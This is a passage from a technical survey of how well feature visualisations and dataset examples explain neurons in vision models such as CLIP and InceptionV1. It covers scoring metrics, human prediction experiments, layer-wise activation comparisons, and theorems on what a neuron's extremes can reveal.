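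The missed errors affect which label a researcher chooses. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neurons of classifiers, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation did best, with 0.88, but dropped to 0.66 when half the inputs were drawn from those that most excited the unit. Precision scored 0.67.

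These results are relevant to CLIP, because the tests included image models and the arithmetic holds for any unit that rarely fires. Checking a label against a neuron's top images measures only precision, so it can't reveal that the label is too broad. By that check, "American politics" would do at least as well as "Donald Trump" for the Trump neuron. Other politicians giving speeches excite the neuron less, which is evidence against the broader label.

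Random label changes are artificial errors, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced labels with real broader categories. They present the two tests as a minimum requirement. A score can pass both and still be misleading. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Top examples against the whole range

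In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how much neurons in language models lose beyond their top examples. They compared the neurons with the learned features of a transcoder, a second network that imitates one layer of a model using a few active items from a large dictionary.

For each trial, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked two units and gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten text excerpts that activated each one. The model had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time. In one version, the ten excerpts for each unit were those that activated it most. In the other, they sorted each unit's recorded activations into ten groups of equal size and drew one excerpt from each group.

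In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the excerpts that activated them most, but noticeably worse on excerpts from across the activation range. Looking only at the top excerpts would therefore have made neurons and features seem about equally coherent.

The sampling differs from the CLIP study's. Bands of equal width represent rare, strong activations as much as common, weak ones, whereas groups with equal numbers of examples consist mostly of the common ones and so better reflect what a unit usually responds to.

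This "whole range" still excludes weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski recorded a neuron only when it was among the most active in its layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word), typically the top 32, 64 or 128. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, giving the layer 20,480 units. With a cutoff of 64, the average unit is recorded for one token in 320. They suspect from informal checks that weaker activations can be just as interpretable, but they didn't test this.

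Learned features can have the same problem as neurons. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) reports that when a transcoder feature has one dominant meaning and some lesser ones, descriptions based on top examples almost always capture only the dominant one. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B fires in passages about anatomy, where it helps the model produce the names of body parts, but another group of its inputs involves hyphenated expressions.

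The CircuitLens method samples 100 activations from a feature's whole range. To choose them, it sorts the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation a weight of 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 10,000 activations then has about twice the total weight of a bin with ten, instead of a thousand times as much. CircuitLens then groups the sampled texts by which earlier parts of the model made the feature fire, and a language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

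"Almost always" is the researchers' impression, not a measured rate. Their scores also don't show whether sampling the whole range gives better descriptions. One score, purity, measures whether a feature fires mainly on inputs that match its description. Averaged over ten layers, CircuitLens scored 0.44 with samples from the whole range and 0.64 with top examples. But the top examples came from a dataset nearly 100 times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sampling from that of more data.

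Both studies examined only language models and relied on other language models to judge or score the results. The reason for caution about top examples also applies to CLIP, since a small sample of them can miss a second meaning in any kind of network, but the size of the effect may differ. For example, Gemma's neurons can have negative outputs, unlike the CLIP neurons. The East Africa neuron responds to different subjects at strong and medium activations, but Goh and colleagues describe it as the first neuron they had studied closely with such a distinct change. Three neurons are too few to estimate how common such changes are in CLIP, though the sorting test that Shabalin and Piotrowski used would work just as well with images.

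## Whether the images help people predict a neuron's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had already run an image version of that sorting test with people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they showed participants images that excite a neuron and asked them to predict its response to new photographs. In the user studies of DEXTER, VITAL and EnergyDPS, participants mostly judged how clear or fitting the synthetic images looked. Someone can find an image clear and still have the wrong idea of the neuron, and checking their predictions against its activation can reveal this.

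### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, the participant sees two new photographs, one that strongly excites the neuron and one that strongly suppresses it. Nine reference images that excite the neuron appear on one side of the photographs, and nine that suppress it appear on the other. The participant picks the photograph they think excites the neuron and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The program then shows the right answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

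The neurons were channels of InceptionV1, and Borowski and colleagues averaged each channel's pre-activation over the whole image. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the preconditioned search from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. A third condition had no reference images.

Borowski and colleagues took the two test photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's range. Out of 50,000 photographs, the suppressing one came from the 20 with the lowest activations, and the exciting one came from those with the 91st to 110th highest. They wanted to give the reference images the best possible chance of helping, so the scores are close to an upper bound.

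In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance without reference images. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

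A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them without such a background, on 80 channels. Participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, so the gap grew from 10 points to 19. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. When participants saw only one exciting image and no suppressing ones, accuracy was 64% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

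Researchers who publish feature visualisations usually pick the neurons they show, so those neurons may not be typical. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked because they looked especially interpretable, most of them from a selection in *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these channels, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone. A test that pooled the two found only a small effect, so hand-picking doesn't explain much of the result.

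The averages don't show how much results varied between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images but nine did with photographs, and for another it was the other way round. A channel in an early layer seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs made this obvious, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspect the reward for variety within each batch of images contributed to this. They also say they were often surprised when participants answered correctly.

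One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but doing so limits what the result means, because participants can do just as well by knowing what usually appears when the neuron fires as by knowing what makes it fire. For example, a participant who sees nine clocks can correctly pick a tenth without realising that the neuron detects curves.

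The synthetic images also excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to match the photographs' activations by stopping the search early, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation say that, unlike photographs, it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which that advantage should matter. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a flat colour. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation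 highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

For example, one copy might hide a dog's head and the other a patch of grass. Both copies show the same dog, so knowing that the channel tends to fire for photographs of dogs doesn't help the participant, who has to know which part of the picture matters.

The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, which should have made the task much easier. The fifth saw no reference images. None of the groups saw suppressing images.

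Participants were right in 67% of trials with synthetic images (the abstract gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Only the difference between having reference images and having none was significant.

Even the group without reference images beat chance, probably because some simple strategies work without any knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer region. People who saw reference images did only about four percentage points better than these rules.

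The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, even though they had designed it, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task may have been very hard for some channels. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, and a square of fixed size can't neatly cover a feature that has another shape or appears in several places. Feature visualisation had no visible advantage in the kind of task where people expected one, but Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 18 channels from one network, so they can't say how often it would help elsewhere.

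Photographs also no longer helped participants more than feature visualisations did in this task. Zimmermann and colleagues had repeated the earlier experiment online with some of the same channels and again found that photographs were better, so moving online doesn't explain the change. A more likely reason is that both test images now came from the same photograph, so participants could no longer pick the one that looked more like the references overall. If so, resemblance explains part of the photographs' advantage in the first task. The lack of suppressing images might also have contributed.

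Both experiments tested the 2017 preconditioned search. Some of the weakness may come from that method, because in the experiment by Fel and colleagues, MACO's images gave people significant help and the older search's did not. But this result doesn't show that either kind of synthetic image is better than photographs.

### Nine models, including two versions of CLIP

Researchers developed feature visualisation largely on InceptionV1, an old and fairly small network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Two were CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with a vision transformer (ViT-B). According to the study, both CLIP models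 learned from 400 million examples in the LAION collection.

The researchers thought larger models might be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons has less need for each one to respond to several things. They drew 84 units at random from each model. For each model and kind of reference image, 63 people completed 40 trials each, which gave 30 answers per unit. Including follow-up experiments, the study covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks for attention and effort.

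The settings that work for InceptionV1 don't carry over to other networks. To keep the comparison fair, Zimmermann and colleagues ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and stopped it only once it had levelled off. They then set the reward for variety separately for each unit, as high as it could go while the images still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

Zimmermann and colleagues had no synthetic images for either vision transformer, so this comparison covers only seven models. The standard search fails on transformers, so Ghiasi and colleagues had adapted it, but their version includes a step that adds large-scale noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this step amounts to trying out random images, and found that the results became unintelligible without it. The experiment therefore provides evidence on synthetic images for the CLIP ResNet-50,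 but none for the CLIP transformer.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all seven models where the two were compared. With photographs, people were right in about 80% of trials for each of the nine models, including both versions of CLIP. The study plots CLIP's individual scores but doesn't state the numbers. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder. Most differences between models were not significant, so the experiment supports the claim that scale brought no large gain in interpretability more strongly than the claim that newer models are harder to interpret.

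One of the nine models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Because the noise in a bare search resembles an adversarial attack, we would expect this network's synthetic images to be clearer. They helped people more than the synthetic images for any other model except InceptionV1, where the difference was not significant. But photographs for the ResNet-50 still helped far more.

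With photographs as references, units in the two CLIP models became easier to predict towards the end of the network. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The OpenAI survey covered the last convolutional layer, so an average over all layers may understate how predictable the neurons in that layer are.

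However, every photograph in these trials came from ImageNet, which has few logos, maps, comics or pictures of written words. For a neuron like the one for Spider-Man, the ImageNet photographs that excite it most might only show spiders. The experiment couldn't test whether people would predict that neuron's response to a comic or a picture of a written word. It also didn't use RN50x4 or the faceted images that Goh and colleagues made.

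### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues then ran harder versions of the task with units from two models, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but used less extreme test photographs. The exciting photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations at the first level, and from the 95th and 85th percentiles at the harder levels.

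Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. With synthetic images it was close to chance. Because those scores had been low to begin with, the researchers tested the harder levels only with photographs, and accuracy kept falling. Units that people found easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

These results fit the observation that a label based on a neuron's strongest activations can fail for the rest of its range. But people would have struggled more with the harder trials even if each neuron detected exactly one thing, because as both photographs move away from the extremes, their activations get closer together, and each may show the feature only partly or not at all.

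A unit might also respond to one subject in the reference images and to another at the 95th percentile, which would make the question unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 random InceptionV1 channels and saw no sign of separate groups, just a single peak that tapered off smoothly. But a unit whose activations form a single peak could still respond to more than one subject. CLIP's East Africa neuron responds to flags at its highest activations and mostly to people at lower ones, and a plot of how often each activation occurs might not show that change. If many units are like that, the sharp drop reflects the units' behaviour as well as people's ability to predict it.

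### Solving the task by elimination

Some participants in the first experiments said they often found the answer by exclusion. If one photograph clearly resembled the suppressing images, the other had to be right. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the suppressing images show that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out one photograph without any idea of what the unit does detect.

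To measure how much this matters, they repeated the task for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, but replaced the exciting reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, at rank 25,000 out of 50,000. These carried almost no information about what excites the unit, so participants who relied on them would have scored 50%. The actual scores, 60.0% for the ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6% for the transformer (1,840 trials, 46 people), were both significantly above chance.

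In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer ranks higher, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. The baselines make the original scores hard to compare, but it isn't obvious that subtraction is the right correction, because people may also have been able to recognise the feature in trials they could solve by elimination.

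Suppose instead that a participant succeeds by elimination with probability *e*, succeeds by recognition with probability *k*, independently of elimination, and guesses if both fail. Then

accuracy = 1 − ½(1 − *e*)(1 − *k*)

With uninformative images, *k* is zero, so a score of 60.0% gives *e* = 0.20 for the ResNet-50, and 53.6% gives *e* = 0.07 for the transformer. Putting these values into the formula with the original scores gives *k* ≈ 0.58 for the ResNet-50 and *k* ≈ 0.57 for the transformer. On this assumption, the two models are nearly tied. The control experiment shows that the ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

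Elimination may also have widened the gap between photographs and synthetic images. In the photograph condition, the suppressing references were photographs too, and a test photograph is probably easier to match to those than to synthetic images. Elimination can't explain the whole gap, because participants also did better with photographs (73% to 64%) when they saw a single exciting image and no suppressing ones. The occlusion task had no suppressing images either, so elimination can't have affected its near tie between photographs and synthetic images.

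### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In the first, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to appear. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The study compared six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images, CLIP and the later SigLIP were trained to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. All except ViT-S were about the same size. Participants judged learned features rather than single neurons. The researchers extracted these features from each model's last layer with a sparse autoencoder, then selected the three that contributed most to the classification of each of 559 ImageNet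 photographs.

The score for a click depends on a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the photograph contributes to the feature's activation. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one, and let *m* be the same share for the average heatmap value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and *s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

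If *m* is 0.6, for example, a click with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.875 and one with *p* = 0.3 scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance. But random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.45 in this example and lower for a feature concentrated in a small area, where *m* is higher.

The researchers scored the written descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, a CLIP model measured how well each description matched the most active regions of nine photographs that excite the feature, with mismatched pairs averaging 0.19. For agreement, a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. After the usual attention checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the localizability scores (for the clicks) out of 100, and adds a second set of scores for the same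 clicks, based on a different method of making heatmaps:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 79.7 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 79.6 |
| Localizability, second heatmap method | 69.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.260 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.433 | 0.458 |
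| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.38 | 3.68 | 3.41 |

CLIP and SigLIP both scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure. In localizability, SigLIP trails ViT-B by about 15 points with either kind of heatmap. CLIP trails it by 6.3 points with the first kind but only 1.6 with the second, which also places CLIP above the smaller supervised model. The evidence that people find features harder to locate is therefore much weaker for CLIP than for SigLIP.

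CLIP's lower agreement score doesn't depend on heatmaps, so it is better evidence that people find its features harder to interpret. The plausibility scores may be biased, because a CLIP model judged descriptions of CLIP's own features. But when Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare images and text, ViT-B still scored higher than CLIP, SigLIP and both DINO models each time.

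The sparse autoencoder may account for part of CLIP's result, though unstable features don't explain the deficit. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model, only about half of CLIP's features had a close match in it, compared with 80% for ViT-B. But counting only the matched features lowered CLIP's localizability from 79.7 to 76.4. The choice of photographs may matter more, because it favours features that help sort images into ImageNet categories and leaves out much of what CLIP learned from captions. The same CLIP features kept coming up, so the selection produced 545 different features for CLIP, compared with 1,305 for ViT-B.

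Models that did better at classifying or segmenting images did not have more interpretable features. The best predictor of interpretability was localizability, or how concentrated a feature's activation was, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This makes sense because a feature that responds to a beak gives people something more definite to point at than one that responds to most of the scene. With only six models, though, other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

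People were poor judges of how well they had understood a model's features. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest scores for localizability and agreement. Across the six models, confidence had rank correlations of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar problem with synthetic images. Confident answers were more accurate for almost every model when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when they were synthetic. A researcher's confidence about what a synthetic image shows is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

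Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues always saw a synthetic image made with MACO alongside nine photographs that excite the feature and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it fires. They may have worked out the answer from the photographs and heatmaps alone. Measuring what the synthetic image adds would require another group who see only the photographs and heatmaps.

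## Whether optimised images are processed like photographs, and what a maximum can prove

Researchers can also test synthetic images without asking people about them. If an image optimised for a classifier's "cat" output shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this on an unmodified InceptionV1 with images from the preconditioned search in *Feature Visualization*. They also worked out how much anyone could learn about a neuron from its maximum if the search worked perfectly.

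### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used the network's output neurons because the category each one should respond to is known. They picked ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random and made ten synthetic images for each. They ran these images and ImageNet photographs through the network, recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sublayers, and compared the images in pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

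The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 for one photograph of a cat and 40, 12, 3 and 1 for another. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. If a synthetic image produces activations of 2, 9, 0 and 5, its rank correlation with either photograph is 0.

Two unrelated photographs can also have correlated activations, for example because some channels fire strongly for almost any image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results for each layer:

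score = (*S* − *D*) / (*P* − *D*)

Here *S* is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same category, *P* is the average between two photographs of the same category, and *D* is the average between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means the synthetic images resemble photographs of their category as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the synthetic images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other categories do.

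The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of those layers, the network processed a synthetic cat no more like a photograph of a cat than it did a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third, but we would expect that however the earlier layers processed the image, because the search increases an output neuron's activation and the last few layers determine that activation. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in late layers may come from different paths.

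The low scores in the earliest layers matter less, since those layers respond to simple things such as edges, and a useful picture could have unusual edges or colours. The scores also stayed low in the middle layers, which is more worrying because neurons there were supposed to respond to parts of objects.

Comparing every pair of ImageNet's validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used only a sample of pairs for the ten categories. They used every pair for cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute, and got the same overall result.

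### What the score can and cannot show

The comparison goes value by value, and the largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. A synthetic image with dog ears all over it will activate an ear channel in places where a photograph of one dog doesn't. The scaling partly accounts for this, because dogs also appear in different places in different photographs.

The scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If *P* is 0.12 and *D* is 0.10 in some layer, a score of 0 means the synthetic images fall short by a correlation of only 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01.

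A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images scored badly just because they were unlike anything in the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated *P* and *D* with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard models, and from NINCO, which contains only things outside those categories. In both collections, activations were still much more similar between photographs of the same category than between synthetic images and photographs, except in the last few layers.

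Unfamiliar subjects are therefore not enough to explain the low scores. But NINCO's images are photographs, with photographic textures and frequencies, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images may be much further from the training data. The cause makes little difference to someone who wants to use synthetic images as explanations, since the network processes them differently from photographs either way.

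Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is well supported for the intermediate steps in the network they tested, where a synthetic image of a cat would activate different neurons from a photograph of one. But an image full of cat faces can still correctly suggest that an output neuron responds to cats, even if it excites that neuron through different intermediate neurons than a photograph would.

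Passing the test would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the neuron does not respond to the cow. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, but they can still mislead, as the clocks did for the curve detector.

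The test also assumes that nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone who alters a model can make its feature visualisations misleading, so they advise against relying on the method to audit a model someone else trained.

### Later methods

Zhou and colleagues offer a reason why the best image may be unlike a photograph even when a penalty favours natural-looking images. In many dimensions, the single most probable item can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Maximising *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) is like looking for the sequence of 100 heads. Zhou and colleagues call this "typical-set mismatch", and it is why EnergyDPS draws samples instead. Their main experiments don't show whether those samples activate the same intermediate neurons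 as photographs.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the layer-by-layer comparison, using ordinary (Pearson) correlation, to test a method that starts from a photograph *x*₀ and looks for

*x*\* = argmax [ *f*(*τ*(*x*)) − *λ*‖*g*(*τ*(*x*)) − *g*(*τ*(*x*₀))‖ ]

Here *g* gives the activations in a chosen layer, and *τ* is the same random transformation applied to both images. The penalty grows as the network's response to the new image moves away from its response to the photograph. Each step averages over 16 transformations.

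Conventional feature visualisations were again processed differently from photographs. Images from the new method were processed like photographs, and on average they correlated more strongly with photographs of their category than those photographs did with one another. When *λ* was zero, the images moved closer to conventional visualisations.

This result comes partly from the method, which starts from a photograph and penalises moving far from it. The optimised images may do better than the photographs because exaggerating a category's common features brings an image closer to the category's average, which usually correlates better with the members than they do with one another.

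The method can still mislead viewers. "School bus" was among the categories that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most, but optimising the photograph for "school bus" still changed it a great deal. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends masking the optimised picture with a map of which parts of the original photograph contributed to the activation.

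Görgün and colleagues examined activations in only one layer, the one before the output, for images of five dog breeds. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, photographs formed five clusters, one per breed. Images from the preconditioned search all fell on a single point away from the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the right clusters. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, fell in the right clusters too, but the dogs in them were hard to recognise. An image can therefore produce realistic activations in a late layer and still be of little use to a person.

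VITAL copies the activation statistics of photographs, so its success here is partly built in, like the result for accentuated images. It could still do badly in a comparison by position, because it ignores where the activations occur. MACO, by Fel and colleagues, uses a fixed spectrum, which removes one difference from photographs but may not be enough to make the middle layers respond normally.

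Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison for CLIP. The test would need changes, because CLIP's image encoder has no output neurons for fixed categories, and someone would have to choose suitable images for each neuron. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to both comics and rendered words, which probably activate quite different early neurons. Its preferred images might then have little in common in those layers, so a fair test would compare each faceted visualisation with real images of the same facet.

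### Two neurons with the same extremes

A synthetic image could pass every such test and still tell us little about weaker activations. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and consider two neurons:

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x*⁵⁰

The neurons *f* and *g* both have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so a perfect search for these extremes would return the same results for both. But at *x* = 0.9, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives about 0.005. Half of all inputs push *f* above 0.5, while *g* exceeds 0.5 only when *x* is above 0.986.

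Someone who has seen only the extremes can't tell which of these two neurons they are studying. Any activation they predict at *x* = 0.9 will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them. The curve detector in InceptionV1 rarely fires strongly, so it is more like *g* than *f*, but we know this from sampling its activations, not from its preferred images.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. A neuron is a function *f* that takes *d* numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation finds the true extremes:

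Φ(*f*) = (*x*min, *x*max, *f*min, *f*max)

For a neuron *f*, the feature visualisation Φ(*f*) consists of the inputs that excite the neuron least and most, and its activations for them. A prediction rule *D* turns these four items into a predicted activation for every possible input. *D* can be any rule, including a person's judgement. The error ‖*f* − *D*(Φ(*f*))‖∞ is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation over all inputs.

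**Proposition 1.** There is a rule *D* such that, for every *f*,

‖*f* − *D*(Φ(*f*))‖∞ ≤ (*f*max − *f*min)/2

The rule is to predict the midpoint of the minimum and maximum activations for every input. If activations range from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The rule uses only the two activation values, not the images.

**Theorem 1.** Take the class of all functions, or of neural networks, trained neural networks, piecewise affine functions or monotonic functions. For every rule *D* and every *f* in the class, there is an *f*′ in the same class such that Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*) and

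‖*f*′ − *D*(Φ(*f*′))‖∞ ≥ (*f*′max − *f*′min)/2

Some other function in the class has exactly the same extremes, and for that function the largest error is at least as big as the largest error the halfway rule allows.

The proof uses two simple functions. When the minimum is at 0 and the maximum at 1, they are

early(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*) and late(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

The early function reaches its maximum by *x* = 0.5, where the late function is only about to rise. At that point, one is 1 and the other is 0, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The late function is a single ReLU neuron, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −1. (Both functions have flat stretches, so their extremes aren't at a single place. Tilting the flat parts very slightly fixes this and hardly changes the error.)

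Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether the activation for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let *m* be the value halfway between them, and let **1**[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

**Theorem 2.** For the classes in Theorem 1, and also for convex functions, for every *D* and every *f* that is not constant there is an *f*′ in the same class such that Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*) and

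‖**1**[*f*′ > *m*] − **1**[*D*(Φ(*f*′)) > *m*]‖∞ = 1

The rule therefore gives the wrong answer for at least one input. The early and late functions are on different sides of 0.5 for every *x* between 0.25 and 0.75, so any answer for an *x* in that range is wrong for one of them.

### What we would need to know about the neuron

Geirhos and colleagues then ask which assumptions about a function would make its extremes informative enough:

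| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value, exactly or to a chosen accuracy? | Can we tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise error | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping linear pieces) | No | No |
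| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means that, apart from a few special cases, every function in the class has a counterpart that shares its extremes but would make the prediction wrong. Some predictions can still be right. "Yes" means that one rule works for every function in the class at every input.

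For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the error, a quarter of the range instead of half. The true worst case is closer to half the range, because *x* and *x*⁵⁰ are both convex and any rule has an error of at least about 0.45 for one of them.

Knowing a limit on a function's steepness can narrow the range of its possible values between known points. If a function rises from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line. With a limit of 1.2, its value at *x* = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, both the early and the late function are possible, and the value at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. Deep networks can be very steep, as adversarial examples show.

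It may seem odd that extremes don't determine an affine function with two inputs. Consider

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *ax*₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*₂), where *a* is between 0 and 1

The neuron's minimum activation is always 0, at (0, 1), and its maximum is always 1, at (1, 0). But its activation at (1, 1) is *a*, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. The input that excites it most shows that the neuron responds most strongly to a bright first pixel and a dark second one, but not how much each pixel matters.

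This result depends on letting each pixel vary separately between 0 and 1. With the fixed-length constraint that Erhan and colleagues used, the best input does show how much each pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can make affine functions predictable. So added penalties and constraints don't always make a visualisation less informative, although this argument covers only affine neurons.

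The theorems can also be extended to dataset examples. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently near them. Sampling a neuron's whole activation range avoids this problem because it measures the activations that the theorems do not determine.

### How likely the bad cases are

One objection is that these are worst-case results, which show that a misleading neuron could exist in each class but not that training produces many of them. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions, and that each could be extended to a large family of similar ones. They concede that some functions may be more likely than others, depending on the training data. Settling this would require knowing which functions training tends to produce from realistic data, which they leave as an open problem.

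Although the theorem applies to trained networks, it does not show how often training on photographs would produce such a neuron, because the training data in the proof can be chosen to fit the desired function. To get the late function, for example, the proof uses data whose average label at every *x* equals late(*x*). The theorem therefore covers networks trained ideally on some possible data.

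The theorems' use of largest error to judge a rule also matters. Geirhos and colleagues say they chose this measure for convenience and that others would give similar results with different constants. But average error gives a more favourable result even for their own early and late functions. Predicting a straight line between the extremes gives a largest error of 0.5 for both functions, the same as the halfway rule. The average error over all inputs is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the halfway rule.

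For both functions, the straight line also correctly predicts which extreme the activation is closer to on 75% of inputs. So someone can be wrong about particular inputs, as Theorem 2 requires, and still do well above chance overall. But an image has about 150,000 dimensions instead of one, and the same advantage isn't guaranteed there.

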